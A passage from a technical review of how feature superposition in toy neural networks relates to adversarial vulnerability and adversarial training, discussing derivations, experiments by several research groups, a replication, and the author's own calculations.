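In the synthetic task, each number in the input is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The trained encoder gives all the evidence for a class $c$ nearly the same direction, which is close to $w_c$. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for any class $\ell$ in proportion to $w_\ell \cdot (w_k - w_j)$.

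If the class directions were orthonormal, this attack would change only the evidence for $j$ and $k$. It could flip the model's ranking of $j$ and $k$ only by giving $k$ more evidence than $j$, which would also change the correct answer. When directions overlap, the attacker can also flip the ranking by changing the evidence for unrelated classes, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. The proof holds for any linear model, with or without superposition, but superposition matters because it makes the inner products with unrelated classes nonzero. PGD finds perturbations close to those given by this formula, as the next section describes.

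The three-class models A and B from the previous section show that two models can compress by the same amount and still have different best attacks. Both have three directions in a plane, so their matrices have the same rank. If the encoder columns equal the class directions, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 is proportional to $(-1, 1, 0)$ in A and to $(-1, 1, -\sqrt2)$ in B. In the account of Stevinson and colleagues, the rank limits the space in which directions can lie, and the arrangement of the directions within that space determines which perturbations work. They see this as a refinement of earlier work that linked low-rank weights to adversarial vulnerability.

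In model B, a perturbation of length 0.5 moves the input from $(1, 0, 0)$ to about $(0.75, 0.25, -0.35)$, where classes 1 and 2 have equal scores even though there is still three times as much evidence for class 1 as for class 2. In model A, classes 1 and 2 tie only at $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, where the evidence is also tied. But A is vulnerable too, because class 3, whose direction lies between the other two, overtakes class 1 well before that, once the input passes about $(0.71, 0.29, 0)$ (own calculations). The proposition covers only one pair of classes at a time, and as Stevinson and colleagues note, an attack aimed at a particular class may have to cross other boundaries.

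### How sensitive one output is

While output $i$ of the toy model is active, the ReLU passes changes straight through, so the limit that the previous section gave for the linear readout applies. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can change the output by at most $\varepsilon s_i$, where the sensitivity $s_i$ is

$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2} = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\sqrt{D_i}}.$$

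The second step uses the definition of feature dimensionality $D_i$. If a feature's direction has length one, its sensitivity is $1/\sqrt{D_i}$, which is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself and 1.41 for a member of an antipodal pair.

For $m$ represented features of length one, the average of $s_i^2$ is the total of all squared inner products divided by $m$. The previous section showed that this total is at least $m^2/n$, so

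$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^2 \;\ge\; \frac{m}{n}.$$

Equality holds exactly when the directions form a tight frame, $WW^\top = (m/n)\,I$. Every feature then has the same sensitivity, $\sqrt{m/n}$, because $s_i^2 = w_i^\top WW^\top w_i$ (own derivation).

By this measure, antipodal pairs are no safer than any other evenly spread arrangement with two features per dimension.

The result also implies that if a standard model already spreads its features evenly, adversarial training can't lower the mean-square sensitivity by rearranging their directions. The model has to represent fewer features or shorten their vectors. In 20 dimensions, going from 60 evenly spread features to 46 lowers the sensitivity from 1.73 to 1.52. Cutting every squared length from 1 to 0.9 lowers it by 10%, but each feature's output is then 90% of its true value before the bias is added (own calculations).

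### What the ReLU changes

The calculation so far covers one active output at a time. It leaves out the outputs that the ReLU holds at zero, and the sign of an overlap matters for those.

An antipodal pair with $W = [1, -1]$, no bias and the input $(a, 0)$ has a hidden value of $a$ and outputs of $a$ and 0. The best perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ moves the hidden value by $1.41\varepsilon$, which moves the first output by the same amount. The second output stays at zero because its value before the ReLU is close to $-a$. The total squared change is therefore $2\varepsilon^2$. Without the ReLU, the second output would move equally far in the opposite direction, and the total would be $4\varepsilon^2$.

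If the two features pointed the same way, $W = [1, 1]$, their dimensionalities and sensitivities would not change. But both outputs would be active, so the total would be $4\varepsilon^2$ even with the ReLU. Although a well-trained model would not learn this matrix, because it makes the features indistinguishable, the comparison isolates the effect of the sign.

Antipodal pairs keep this advantage in larger models. Consider an empty input, zero bias and an evenly spread arrangement. Moving the hidden vector by $\Delta h$ opens the outputs with $w_j \cdot \Delta h > 0$, and moving it by $-\Delta h$ opens the others. The squared output changes from the two moves add up to

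$$\sum_j (w_j \cdot \Delta h)^2 = \frac{m}{n}\,\|\Delta h\|^2,$$

so the worse of the two causes at least half of this. Antipodal pairs split the total equally in every direction. With two features per dimension, the worst attack on them causes a total squared change of $2\varepsilon^2$. It causes $4\varepsilon^2$ when four directions lie 45 degrees apart, because a single push can open all four outputs (own derivation).

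This explanation has limits. The ReLU protects the partner of an active feature only if the active feature is strong enough. At $a = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can push the hidden value to −0.04, which erases the first feature and makes the second appear. The comparison at zero bias also overstates the advantage of antipodal pairs, since models with positive overlaps learn negative biases that absorb small pushes. In the pentagon with squared length 1.45 and bias −0.45, an attack on an empty input has no effect until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.2. Once a feature is active, however, its output has a sensitivity of 2.29, compared with 1.41 for an antipodal pair. Most of that difference comes from the longer vectors the pentagon needs to offset its bias (own calculations).

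Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability dips where their toy models form antipodal pairs, but did not explain why. Two plausible reasons are that the partner feature's output is closed and that the feature vectors are shorter. Neither is enough to predict the size of the dip, because that depends on how often features are active, how strong they are and what biases the model has learned.

### Average-case and worst-case training

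To explain why adversarial training should affect superposition, Gorton and Lewis compare two objectives. If $I(x;\theta)$ measures the interference that a model with parameters $\theta$ suffers on input $x$, standard training roughly solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[I(x;\theta)],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training distribution. Adversarial training roughly solves

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\mathcal{D}'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}'}\,[I(x;\theta)],$$

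where $\mathcal{D}'$ ranges over distributions unlike the training data. Overlap that is cheap on average can be expensive in the worst case, so the second objective should favour less of it. They add a parallel from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, whose guarantees cover random conditions and not adversarial ones.

Gorton and Lewis offer this only as an intuition, and it simplifies both standard and adversarial training. Standard training minimises a loss that also rewards representing more features, so interference can remain when the extra features lower the loss by more than the interference raises it. In adversarial training, the attacker can only make small changes to individual training inputs, not choose an arbitrary distribution.

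It is possible to estimate how far apart the average and the worst case are in the toy model. Suppose that the features are independent and that their overlaps have mixed signs, so that natural interference adds up like a series of random steps. Its root-mean-square size is then about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{j \neq i}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the root-mean-square value of a feature. A perturbation with 10% of the typical input norm has length $0.1\,\sigma\sqrt m$, with $m$ here counting all input features. By spending it on the features that overlap with $i$, the attacker can add interference of $0.1\sqrt m$ times the natural amount, whatever the arrangement (own calculation).

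With 100 features, this ratio is 1, so the worst attack at that budget adds about as much interference as is typically present without an attack. When features are sparse, however, natural interference comes in occasional bursts, while an attacker can perturb every input. With 10,000 features, the ratio would be 10. If budgets in real networks scaled in the same way, worst-case training would differ from average-case training much more in those networks than in the small models that provide most of the evidence.

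### A rival account: fragile features

Adversarial training might also change the geometry without directly penalizing overlap between features. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe stop being useful under attack, so an adversarially trained model may drop them. The remaining features can then overlap less because there are fewer of them.

The two accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data and the attacker's budget, while Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to the representation. On the second account, the same feature could be robust if its direction is orthogonal to those that matter for the decision, and fragile if it interferes with them. Both accounts can be true of the same network. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not necessary, and Elhage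 and colleagues were reluctant to guess how much of real networks' vulnerability it explains.

### What formal work on feature learning proves

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) gives the clearest mathematical support for the rival account. It models an image as a set of patches, each containing noise and one of two features that belong to the image's class. The robust feature is strong but occurs in few patches, while the non-robust feature is about as weak as the noise but occurs in most of them. The network has two layers and uses a smoothed ReLU activation that grows cubically near zero.

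Early in training, a filter's weight on a feature grows at a rate that depends on the sum of the cubes of the feature's strengths over all patches. In the paper's simulation, the robust feature has strength 2 in one patch and the non-robust feature has strength 1 in fifteen. The sums are 8 and 15, so the weight on the non-robust feature grows faster. Li and Li prove that standard training in this setting leads to nearly perfect accuracy on clean data and almost none under attack. A successful attack removes the non-robust feature of the true class and adds that of another class, and the attacker can choose this change without seeing the trained model.

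Adversarial training starts the same way. Once the network has learned enough of the non-robust feature, the attack on the training images begins to erase that feature, and the network's weight on it stops growing. The attack can only weaken the robust feature, so its weight keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, the attack budget of 1.2 exceeds the non-robust feature's strength but is only 60% of the robust feature's strength, and the switch happens near epoch 150 of 1,000. The resulting network resists nearly all attacks within the budget.

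Li and Li assume that all the features are orthonormal, which is the key assumption for questions of geometry. They therefore prove that adversarial examples can arise, and that adversarial training can remove them, even when the features in the data don't overlap. Adversarial training makes the weights of the non-robust features small relative to those of the robust features, but the proof doesn't show that the network loses the non-robust features, so a count of represented features with a low cut-off might not change.

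The proof covers two-layer networks trained against a one-step attack. Li and Li leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work. They do find the same pattern on three image datasets, using images rebuilt from the representations of standard and robust networks. These image results warrant some caution because Crawford and colleagues found that images rebuilt from a robust model can retain non-robust features.

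Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, study a simpler learner, a linear classifier with two classes and Gaussian inputs. For such a classifier one can solve the attacker's problem exactly. With weights $\theta$, label $y = \pm1$, input dimension $d$ and a decreasing loss $g$, the loss on an attacked example is

$$g\!\left(\frac{y\,\theta^\top x}{\sqrt d} - \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\theta^\top \Sigma\,\theta}}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

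where the matrix $\Sigma$ sets how far the training perturbations may go in each direction. Adversarial training therefore amounts to subtracting a penalty from every margin, and the penalty is largest when the classifier puts its weight on directions in which the attacker can move far.

Tanner and colleagues divide the input directions into blocks that differ in variance, relevance to the label and exposure to attack. They then calculate the clean and adversarial errors exactly, in the limit where the numbers of input dimensions and training examples grow in proportion. Defending some directions reduces accuracy, but others can be defended without any loss. If all directions are of one type, every form of adversarial training performs equally well once there is plenty of data. "Geometry" in this paper refers to the data and the attack. Since the classifier has no hidden layer, it has no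 superposition, and adversarial training can only redistribute weight among input directions.

An earlier theory comes closer to the interference argument. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, trace some adversarial examples to "small dense mixtures" that build up in a network's hidden weights during standard training. For example, a neuron may respond mainly to one feature but also carry traces of many others. These traces hardly matter on sparse inputs, but an attacker can perturb the input so that their effects add up. Allen-Zhu and Li prove for a ReLU network that standard training leaves it vulnerable to perturbations of a certain size, and that adversarial training with a simple gradient attack makes it robust to all perturbations of that size. They argue that adversarial training works by removing the mixtures, so the network could keep its features and still become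 more robust. Li and Li describe the data in this theory as a sparse coding model with two classes, which differs from the patch-based data in their own.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

The accounts differ most when all features are equally robust. In Gorton and Lewis's toy model, every feature has the same importance, sparsity and range of values, so none is inherently more fragile than another. The interference account still predicts that adversarial training will reduce features per dimension, and that the features lost will vary between random seeds. The fragile-feature account gives no reason for any feature to be lost. The drop in features per dimension that Gorton and Lewis found therefore favours interference as the cause in these models, provided that it reflects lost features and not just shorter vectors.

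The opposite test uses features that differ in fragility and a network with room for all of them. If the features' directions are already orthogonal, there is no interference to reduce, but the fragile-feature account still predicts that the network will shift from non-robust to robust features, as in the theorem of Li and Li.

When features disappear, the fragile-feature account predicts that the remaining ones are arranged as standard training would have arranged them. A fair control is therefore a standard model trained only on the features that the robust model kept. The two models should have the same average overlap relative to the floor and the same share of antipodal pairs. The interference account also allows this result if the attack has an $L_2$ budget, because all evenly spread arrangements are equally sensitive under such a budget. That may be why Gorton and Lewis, who trained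 against $L_2$ attacks, saw little change in their graphs.

As the previous section showed, antipodal pairs are less sensitive than two sets of axes under an $L_\infty$ budget. The interference account therefore predicts that training against $L_\infty$ attacks will concentrate the overlap in fewer pairs of features, even if the number of features stays the same.

If purification applies to feature directions as it does to hidden weights, a robust model trained at any budget should have the same features as the standard model, with fewer small overlaps between them. If the standard model's total squared overlap is already at its floor, it cannot fall without losing features, so removing many small overlaps must make a few others larger. The mean absolute cosine would then fall while the root-mean-square cosine stayed the same.

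## Small models in which geometry is varied and vulnerability measured

Researchers can test the calculations in the previous section by training ordinary models whose feature directions overlap to different degrees and then attacking each model. In most of these experiments, they vary the sparsity of the features or the number of classes that share a layer, which changes the overlap that training produces. Other things change too, which limits what each experiment can prove.

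### Vulnerability and features per dimension

Elhage and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022. They trained ReLU toy models at different sparsities and attacked them with an $L_2$ budget of 10% of the average input norm. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs, where the ReLUs output zero about 99% of the time. They therefore calculated the attack from the weights. For output $i$, the best perturbation is

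$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\frac{(W^\top W)_i}{\|(W^\top W)_i\|_2},$$

where $(W^\top W)_i$ is row $i$ of the Gram matrix. They computed this perturbation for every feature and kept the one that harmed the model most. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a model without superposition, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Algebra alone predicts much of this match. The perturbation $\delta_i$ reaches the sensitivity limit from the previous section, so it changes an active output by $\varepsilon s_i$. If the represented features have length one and are evenly spread, $s_i^2$ equals the number of features per dimension. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the squared change in that output is then proportional to features per dimension (own derivation). The experiment adds evidence that the ReLU and the learned biases do not cancel this effect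 in trained models.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to their toy models of 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models with feature densities spaced logarithmically from 1.0 down to 0.1, where feature density is the probability $1-S$ that a feature is active. With the original attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. As density fell, superposition appeared at about 0.6, and the models began to use arrangements other than antipodal pairs at about 0.25.

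The 30 models lie along a single sweep, and any two quantities that change smoothly in the same direction along a sweep will correlate strongly. For example, the numbers from 0 to 1 correlate at 0.97 with their squares (own calculation). The high correlation therefore cannot show whether vulnerability depends on features per dimension or on something else that changes with sparsity, such as the biases.

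The sweep also cannot separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of their overlap. With the width fixed at 20, the floor on overlap forces the average squared overlap up as the model represents more features. Each additional feature also gives the attacker another input that can affect the hidden layer. Perturbing an ignored feature has no effect on the output because its column in $W$ is zero.

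### The changing test inputs

Gorton and Lewis treat sparsity as an instrumental variable, changing it in order to change superposition. This supports a causal conclusion only if sparsity affects vulnerability through superposition alone. But each model is tested on inputs as sparse as those it was trained on, so the models differ in their test inputs as well as their weights.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge the problem and argue that it should work against their result. When fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs are open, so less of the perturbation can get through. Sparse models should therefore look more robust than they are, but in the sweep they were more vulnerable. They also point to their adversarially trained models, which have different amounts of superposition at the same density and follow the same trend.

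The attacker's shrinking budget strengthens this argument. It is 10% of the typical input norm, which falls from about 0.58 at density 1.0 to 0.18 at density 0.1, the sparse end of the sweep (own calculation, with each active feature taking a random value between 0 and 1). If vulnerability is measured as added error, the upward trend is hard to attribute to the inputs. If it is measured relative to each model's error on clean inputs, the argument is weaker, because that error also changes with density. Neither paper gives the formula for its vulnerability ratio.

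### The dip at the antipodal stage

For their main results, Gorton and Lewis replaced the calculated attack with their single noisy gradient step. The calculated attack is optimal against a single output but can be far from optimal against the total squared error. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for what they call a "striking dip" where the models form antipodal pairs. They list the dip among the findings that need further study.

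Sensitivity is higher for a feature in an antipodal pair (1.41) than for one with its own dimension (1). Based on sensitivity alone, vulnerability should therefore rise as pairs form and level off while the model consists of pairs, without a dip. The near-perfect correlation under the original attack fits this prediction and makes a large dip unlikely.

As the previous section described, the ReLU protects the inactive partner in a pair. This can explain why vulnerability is lower for pairs than for the more crowded arrangements that follow. It doesn't as easily explain why vulnerability is also lower for pairs than in the models just before them, which represent fewer features per dimension. For the same explanation to hold, those earlier models would need to have harmful positive overlaps that disappear when the pairs form. Their Gram matrices could show whether they do.

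Elimadi describes antipodal interference as the configuration that minimizes interference between features, which would also fit the dip. However, antipodal pairs have no less total squared overlap than other evenly spread arrangements, and their only advantage is the sign of the overlap.

The changing inputs may also be part of the explanation. At the antipodal stage, the number of features per dimension levels off while density continues to fall. Gorton and Lewis expect sparse inputs to make models look more robust, and growing superposition no longer offsets that effect at this stage. As density falls from 0.59 to 0.25, the budget shrinks by about a third, and the chance that both members of a pair are active drops from 35% to 6% (own calculations).

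These collisions matter because an attack does more damage where the model is already wrong. For an antipodal pair with no bias, the model reconstructs the input $(0.8, 0)$ perfectly, and a perturbation of length 0.1 adds at most 0.02 to the squared error. For the input $(0.8, 0.4)$, the model returns $(0.4, 0)$, and a perturbation of the same length can add 0.13 (own calculation). As collisions become rarer, the average damage falls even if the weights stay the same.

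This account assumes that vulnerability means added error and that the attacked output is compared with the original input. Attacking all 30 models on the same inputs with the same absolute budget could check it. If the dip disappeared, that would suggest it came more from the test than from antipodal geometry.

### Classifiers with a known right answer

Stevinson and colleagues used a classifier because an attack can change its answer, whereas a reconstruction model's error only varies by degree. Their synthetic task is the one from the previous section, in which the correct class is the one with the most total evidence (the argmax). The input has one block of numbers for each of $m$ classes. When the inputs are uncorrelated, each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The classifier compresses the input to $n$ dimensions before scoring the classes, and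 the trained models reach more than 95% accuracy.

The right answer can be recomputed after every perturbation, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the model's prediction without changing the right answer. In image experiments, researchers usually have to assume that a small perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged.

Stevinson and colleagues first compared the perturbations found by PGD with those predicted by the optimal-attack formula in the previous section. They trained five models of each size and used an $L_2$ budget of 0.2. The average cosine between the found and predicted perturbations was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random perturbations, the average cosine with the prediction was zero. Because the margin changes linearly with the perturbation, a cosine of 0.92 means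 that PGD achieved 92% of the largest possible change for a perturbation of that length (own calculation).

The agreement held under two changes to the experiment. With biases and a ReLU on the class scores, the cosines were still 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger sizes. The comparison excludes the smallest size because some of its outputs got stuck at zero during training. An attack that estimates gradients from small changes in the input, at a budget of 0.1, gave cosines of 0.86 and 0.79 on the same two sizes. Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, gave 0.55 with 90 classes.

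High cosines show that the formula describes the attacks, but as Shi and colleagues note in their review, the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the overlap.

### Removing and adding overlap

When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions became orthogonal, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tested. If each class score is proportional to the total evidence for that class, no perturbation can change the prediction without changing the right answer. The lack of successful attacks therefore mainly confirms that training found this solution, which the task allows but does not guarantee.

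They then kept the width fixed, increased the number of classes, and measured robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack (here with a budget of 0.2). At width 2, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 11.1% with four. At width 5, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5%.

The 92.0% robust accuracy at width 5 can be consistent with the absence of successful attacks, even though both results come from models with one class per dimension. An input that the model gets wrong even without an attack lowers robust accuracy but does not count as a successful attack. If robust accuracy is scored against the original label, perturbations that change the right answer also lower it.

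Adding classes at a fixed width increases the overlap but also makes the task harder, because the correct class's sum must exceed more others. Comparing models with similar numbers of classes and different widths helps separate these effects. Five classes in five dimensions gave 92.0%, while four in two dimensions gave 75.8% and six in two gave 31.0%. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, compared with 11.1% for eight in two. The number of classes can't explain these gaps, so they are better evidence for the effect of compression than the decline from adding classes at either width alone.

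Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class direction to stay orthogonal to all others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes perturbed the inputs for other classes but not those for the orthogonal class. The optimal-attack formula predicts this, since it assigns no perturbation to a class whose direction is orthogonal to both the source and target directions.

An attacker can still push an input from the orthogonal class toward class $k$ by adding evidence for other classes whose directions overlap with $w_k$, which raises the score of $k$. Protecting a class would require its competitors to be free of interference too (own derivation).

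Correlations between the inputs largely determined which arrangement the models learned, and attacks transferred between models whose arrangements matched. The attacks transferred in 5% of cases when the inputs were uncorrelated, 33% when classes were coupled in pairs, and 98% when correlations linked neighbouring classes in a ring.

### An independent replication

In 2026, participants in a summer research fellowship reran the three main experiments on the synthetic classifier: the comparison with the predicted attack, the effect of adding classes, and transfer between models. All three results were in the same direction as the originals, although some of the numbers differed considerably.

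The cosines with the predicted attack were even higher than in the original experiment, rounding to 1.00 at all three sizes. The replicators attribute the increase to letting PGD run to the end, rather than stopping it once the model's output changed. They also added a stricter baseline of only those random perturbations that fooled the model. These had cosines of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 with the predicted attack at the three sizes, so any successful attack tends to point partly in the predicted direction, though PGD came much closer to it.

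They also attacked models with one class per dimension, aiming each attack at a chosen class. The attacks failed, even though the formula predicted the direction of the perturbations as well as it did in models that could be fooled. This supports the point made by Shi and colleagues.

The robust accuracies differed more:

| Classes per dimension | Original, width 2 | Replication, width 2 | Original, width 5 | Replication, width 5 |
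|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The replicators trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which they think explains the higher figures at width 2. They also used a stronger attack, with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The paper describes these settings, but the replicators found them missing from the released code. When they ran that code unchanged at width 5, robust accuracy rose from 95.0% at one class per dimension to 97.0% at two, then fell. With the stronger attack, it fell with each increase in classes per dimension.

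Stevinson and colleagues also conclude that a wider layer makes a model more robust when the number of classes per dimension stays the same, but their own figures show the opposite at one class per dimension. In the replication, the wider model did worse at one and two classes per dimension, about equally well at three, and better only at four. The effect of compression is therefore better supported than the separate benefit of width.

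The replicators also examined classes that tend to be active together. Stevinson and colleagues had proposed that training arranges such classes to minimize interference between them. In the replication, this was true only when the layer was wide enough. In narrower layers, strongly coupled classes moved towards each other until they shared a direction. Elhage and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in the ReLU toy model, where correlated features became orthogonal if possible, moved side by side if not, and merged when there was too little space.

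### Sufficient but not necessary

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that overlap is sufficient to make a small model vulnerable. In the synthetic classifier, attacks fail when the directions are orthogonal and succeed when compression forces them to overlap, and the overlaps predict which inputs the attacker will change. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that overlap is sufficient. They suggest that attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so superposition may matter most in networks short of capacity and be secondary in others.

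The synthetic task cannot show that adversarial examples require overlap between features, because it has no other source of them. It contains no non-robust features, its correct answer depends on all the evidence, and a model with enough dimensions can compute that answer exactly. The theorem of Li and Li covers the opposite case, in which the features are orthonormal and standard training still produces a vulnerable network.

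The attacker in these small models also has unusually direct access to the features, because each input number is a feature value or evidence for a single class, and the attacker can change each one independently. In an image classifier, the attacker changes pixels, and the layers between the pixels and the features determine which combinations of features a small change can produce. Two overlapping feature directions may therefore do little harm if no small change to the image activates the wrong one. Stevinson and colleagues also tested the link between overlap and attacks in vision transformers, using the directions of the output classes.

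The sparsity sweeps and the synthetic classifiers use ordinary training, so they cannot show what adversarial training does to the geometry. Elhage and colleagues, and Gorton and Lewis, tested that separately by also training toy models on attacked inputs. A model could become more robust by reducing overlap, but it could also shorten its feature vectors, change its biases or rely on less fragile features. The SAE counts of Bereska and colleagues suggest that the number of features need not fall.

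## Small models trained adversarially

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training to remove superposition from the ReLU toy model. To limit computation, they attacked one randomly chosen feature at each step, using the perturbation calculated from the weights. Superposition decreased, but it disappeared only when the perturbation was 80% as long as the input. A perturbation of that length can erase features that account for 64% of the input's squared length (own calculation), so it is hardly small. They thought stronger attacks might work better, but they tried other approaches first because adversarial training was complex and computationally demanding.

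Stevinson and colleagues leave the effect of adversarial training on feature geometry to future work, so the evidence from small models with known features comes mainly from two later studies of the toy model, both of which use 100 features in 20 dimensions.

### Fewer features, similar graphs

Gorton and Lewis trained new toy models for 150,000 steps on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, over the same range of sparsities as their standard models. The attack was their single noisy gradient step, with a budget of 10% of the input's norm.

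Adversarial training made the models less vulnerable, and at any given sparsity the robust models had fewer features per dimension than the standard ones. Gorton and Lewis also examined one standard and one robust model in detail. Attacked inputs activated many overlapping features in the standard model, but in the robust model they activated about as few features as clean inputs did. The mean off-diagonal interference in the Gram matrix was about twice as large in the standard model. Yet when they drew overlap graphs for pairs of models trained at the same sparsity, they found "strikingly similar superposition geometries".

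Gorton and Lewis take the lower interference as a sign that adversarial training reorganised the features, but their graphs suggest that it preserved the structure. These interpretations are only loosely compatible. A model with 46 features in 20 dimensions can't have the same arrangement as one with 60, but both could group their features into similar small clusters.

Training time may also differ between the two groups. Gorton and Lewis trained the robust models for 150,000 steps, citing the common practice of training such models for longer, but they give no figure for the standard models. Training length could itself affect the geometry, since Elhage and colleagues saw features jump between dimensionalities and swap places during training, with sudden drops in the loss. Training the standard models for 150,000 steps as well would make the comparison fairer.

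### What a twofold drop in interference requires

The overlap floor shows how much of the twofold difference could come from losing features. Suppose a model represents $k$ of the 100 features, with vectors of length one spread as evenly as possible over $n$ dimensions, and let $\phi = k/n$ be its features per dimension. The squared overlaps then add up to exactly the floor:

$$\sum_{i \neq j}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = \frac{k^2}{n} - k = n\,\phi(\phi - 1).$$

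If the reported figure is an average of squares over the whole matrix, it halves whenever $\phi(\phi-1)$ halves:

| Standard model, features in 20 dimensions | Features per dimension | Features left when squared interference has halved | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 26 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 46 | 2.3 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 60 | 3.0 |

Losing between 13% and 25% of the features is enough, even if the rest are spread as evenly as before. If the figure is an average of absolute values, the required loss depends on how the features are arranged, but it can again be modest. For example, twenty antipodal pairs (40 features) have twice the total overlap of ten pairs plus ten features that each have their own dimension (30 features). (All values are this report's own calculations.)

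Shorter feature vectors could also halve the interference, but with a larger drawback, because they shrink each feature's readout. Multiplying every squared length by 0.71 scales every inner product by the same factor, which halves the squared inner products but leaves each readout at 71% of its true value before the bias. Halving the absolute values of the inner products takes a factor of 0.5, which leaves each readout at 50%. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a model that relies on a ReLU to suppress interference needs feature vectors of roughly length one, so $\|W\|_F^2$ grows in proportion to the number of represented features. That reasoning applies to standard training, and slightly shorter vectors might help under attack. A 10% cut in squared length would reduce the number of features a 60-feature model has to lose from 14 to 10 (own calculation).

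Dividing each row of the Gram matrix by its diagonal entry cancels any uniform change in length. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* illustrates the need for this with three unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Shrinking their readout weights to a tenth or a twentieth of the normal size lowers the largest interference from 0.5 to 0.05. Scaling every readout back up so that it returns its own feature at full strength raises the interference to 0.5 again.

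The twofold difference is therefore weak evidence for a new arrangement. Measuring the features per dimension in the two models that Gorton and Lewis compared would help show whether the number of features explains it. If $\phi(\phi-1)$ also halved, fewer features would explain the whole difference. If it fell by much less, the standard model must have had more overlap than its features required, and adversarial training removed some of the excess.

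### Robustness that the amount of superposition does not explain

Gorton and Lewis also noticed that robust models are often harder to attack than expected from their number of features per dimension. They conjecture that some patterns of overlap are less vulnerable than others, which would fit the dip in vulnerability at the antipodal stage.

A simpler possibility is that adversarial training changes the biases $b$ and leaves $W^\top W$ untouched, which none of the geometric measures can detect. For an antipodal pair with no bias, whose features are each active 10% of the time, an attack of length 0.1 causes a squared error of 0.02 on inputs with at most one active feature. With a bias of −0.1 on both outputs, the error falls to 0.002 when neither feature is active and rises to 0.058 when one is. Since most inputs contain neither, the average error under attack falls by about 40% with no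 change in the geometry (own calculation).

Negative biases could also make a model look more robust than it is. Gorton and Lewis used the same type of attack, one noisy gradient step, for training and their main tests. The noise added before the step is too small to activate an output whose bias is well below zero, so the gradient step doesn't take that output into account, even if a full-sized perturbation could activate it. The attack that Elhage and colleagues calculate from the weights doesn't need gradients, so it would expose this problem.

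One could measure the role of the biases directly by freezing the $W$ of a standard model and retraining only $b$ on attacked inputs. If this reproduced most of the unexplained robustness, little of it would be left to attribute to the pattern of overlap.

### Features that disappear from uniform data

In an August 2026 preprint, Elimadi set out to explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. The experiments use the same toy model size, equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, and 150,000 training steps. Elimadi trained one standard and one robust model at each of four sparsity levels: 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. The robust model had fewer features per dimension at all four levels, and the gap widened as sparsity increased. The preprint also reports that the robust models had lower "representational power", but this is $\|W\|_F^2$, which is 20 times the features per dimension and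 so adds no independent evidence.

At every level, more individual feature vectors had lengths below 0.01 in the robust model than in the standard one. Gorton and Lewis's measure couldn't distinguish lost features from shorter vectors, but this count shows that at least some features are lost.

It is unclear how general the effect is. Elimadi chose the four levels because the robust model consistently drops more features in that range. Both models drop most features at a sparsity of 0.7 or below and keep all of them at 0.98 or above. The effect therefore appears at every level tested partly because of how the levels were chosen. Both studies also used only one attack size, 10% of the input norm. In small classifiers trained on three-class tasks, Bereska and colleagues found that mild adversarial training raised their SAE-based feature count, while stronger training lowered it.

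The inputs also differ from those of the original toy model, which the preprint doesn't discuss. Elimadi draws a value between 0 and 1 for each feature and sets it to zero unless it exceeds the sparsity $S$. Active values therefore lie between $S$ and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, and at $S = 0.90$ the features are nearly binary. The lower number of features per dimension is a useful replication on different inputs, but the sparsities at which Gorton and Lewis saw the arrangement of features change may not apply to these inputs.

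Elimadi attributes the loss of features to distinct classes of robust and non-robust features, but these data contain only one class, because all 100 features have the same distribution and the same weight in the loss. The attacker also cannot erase any active feature, because the attack budget is between 0.30 and 0.42 at the four levels, while the smallest active values are between 0.78 and 0.90 (own calculations). Training could still make a feature fragile by giving it a direction close to those of other features, but that would be interference. This part of the preprint therefore supports interference better than it supports the explanation it was meant to test.

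### The seventy small features

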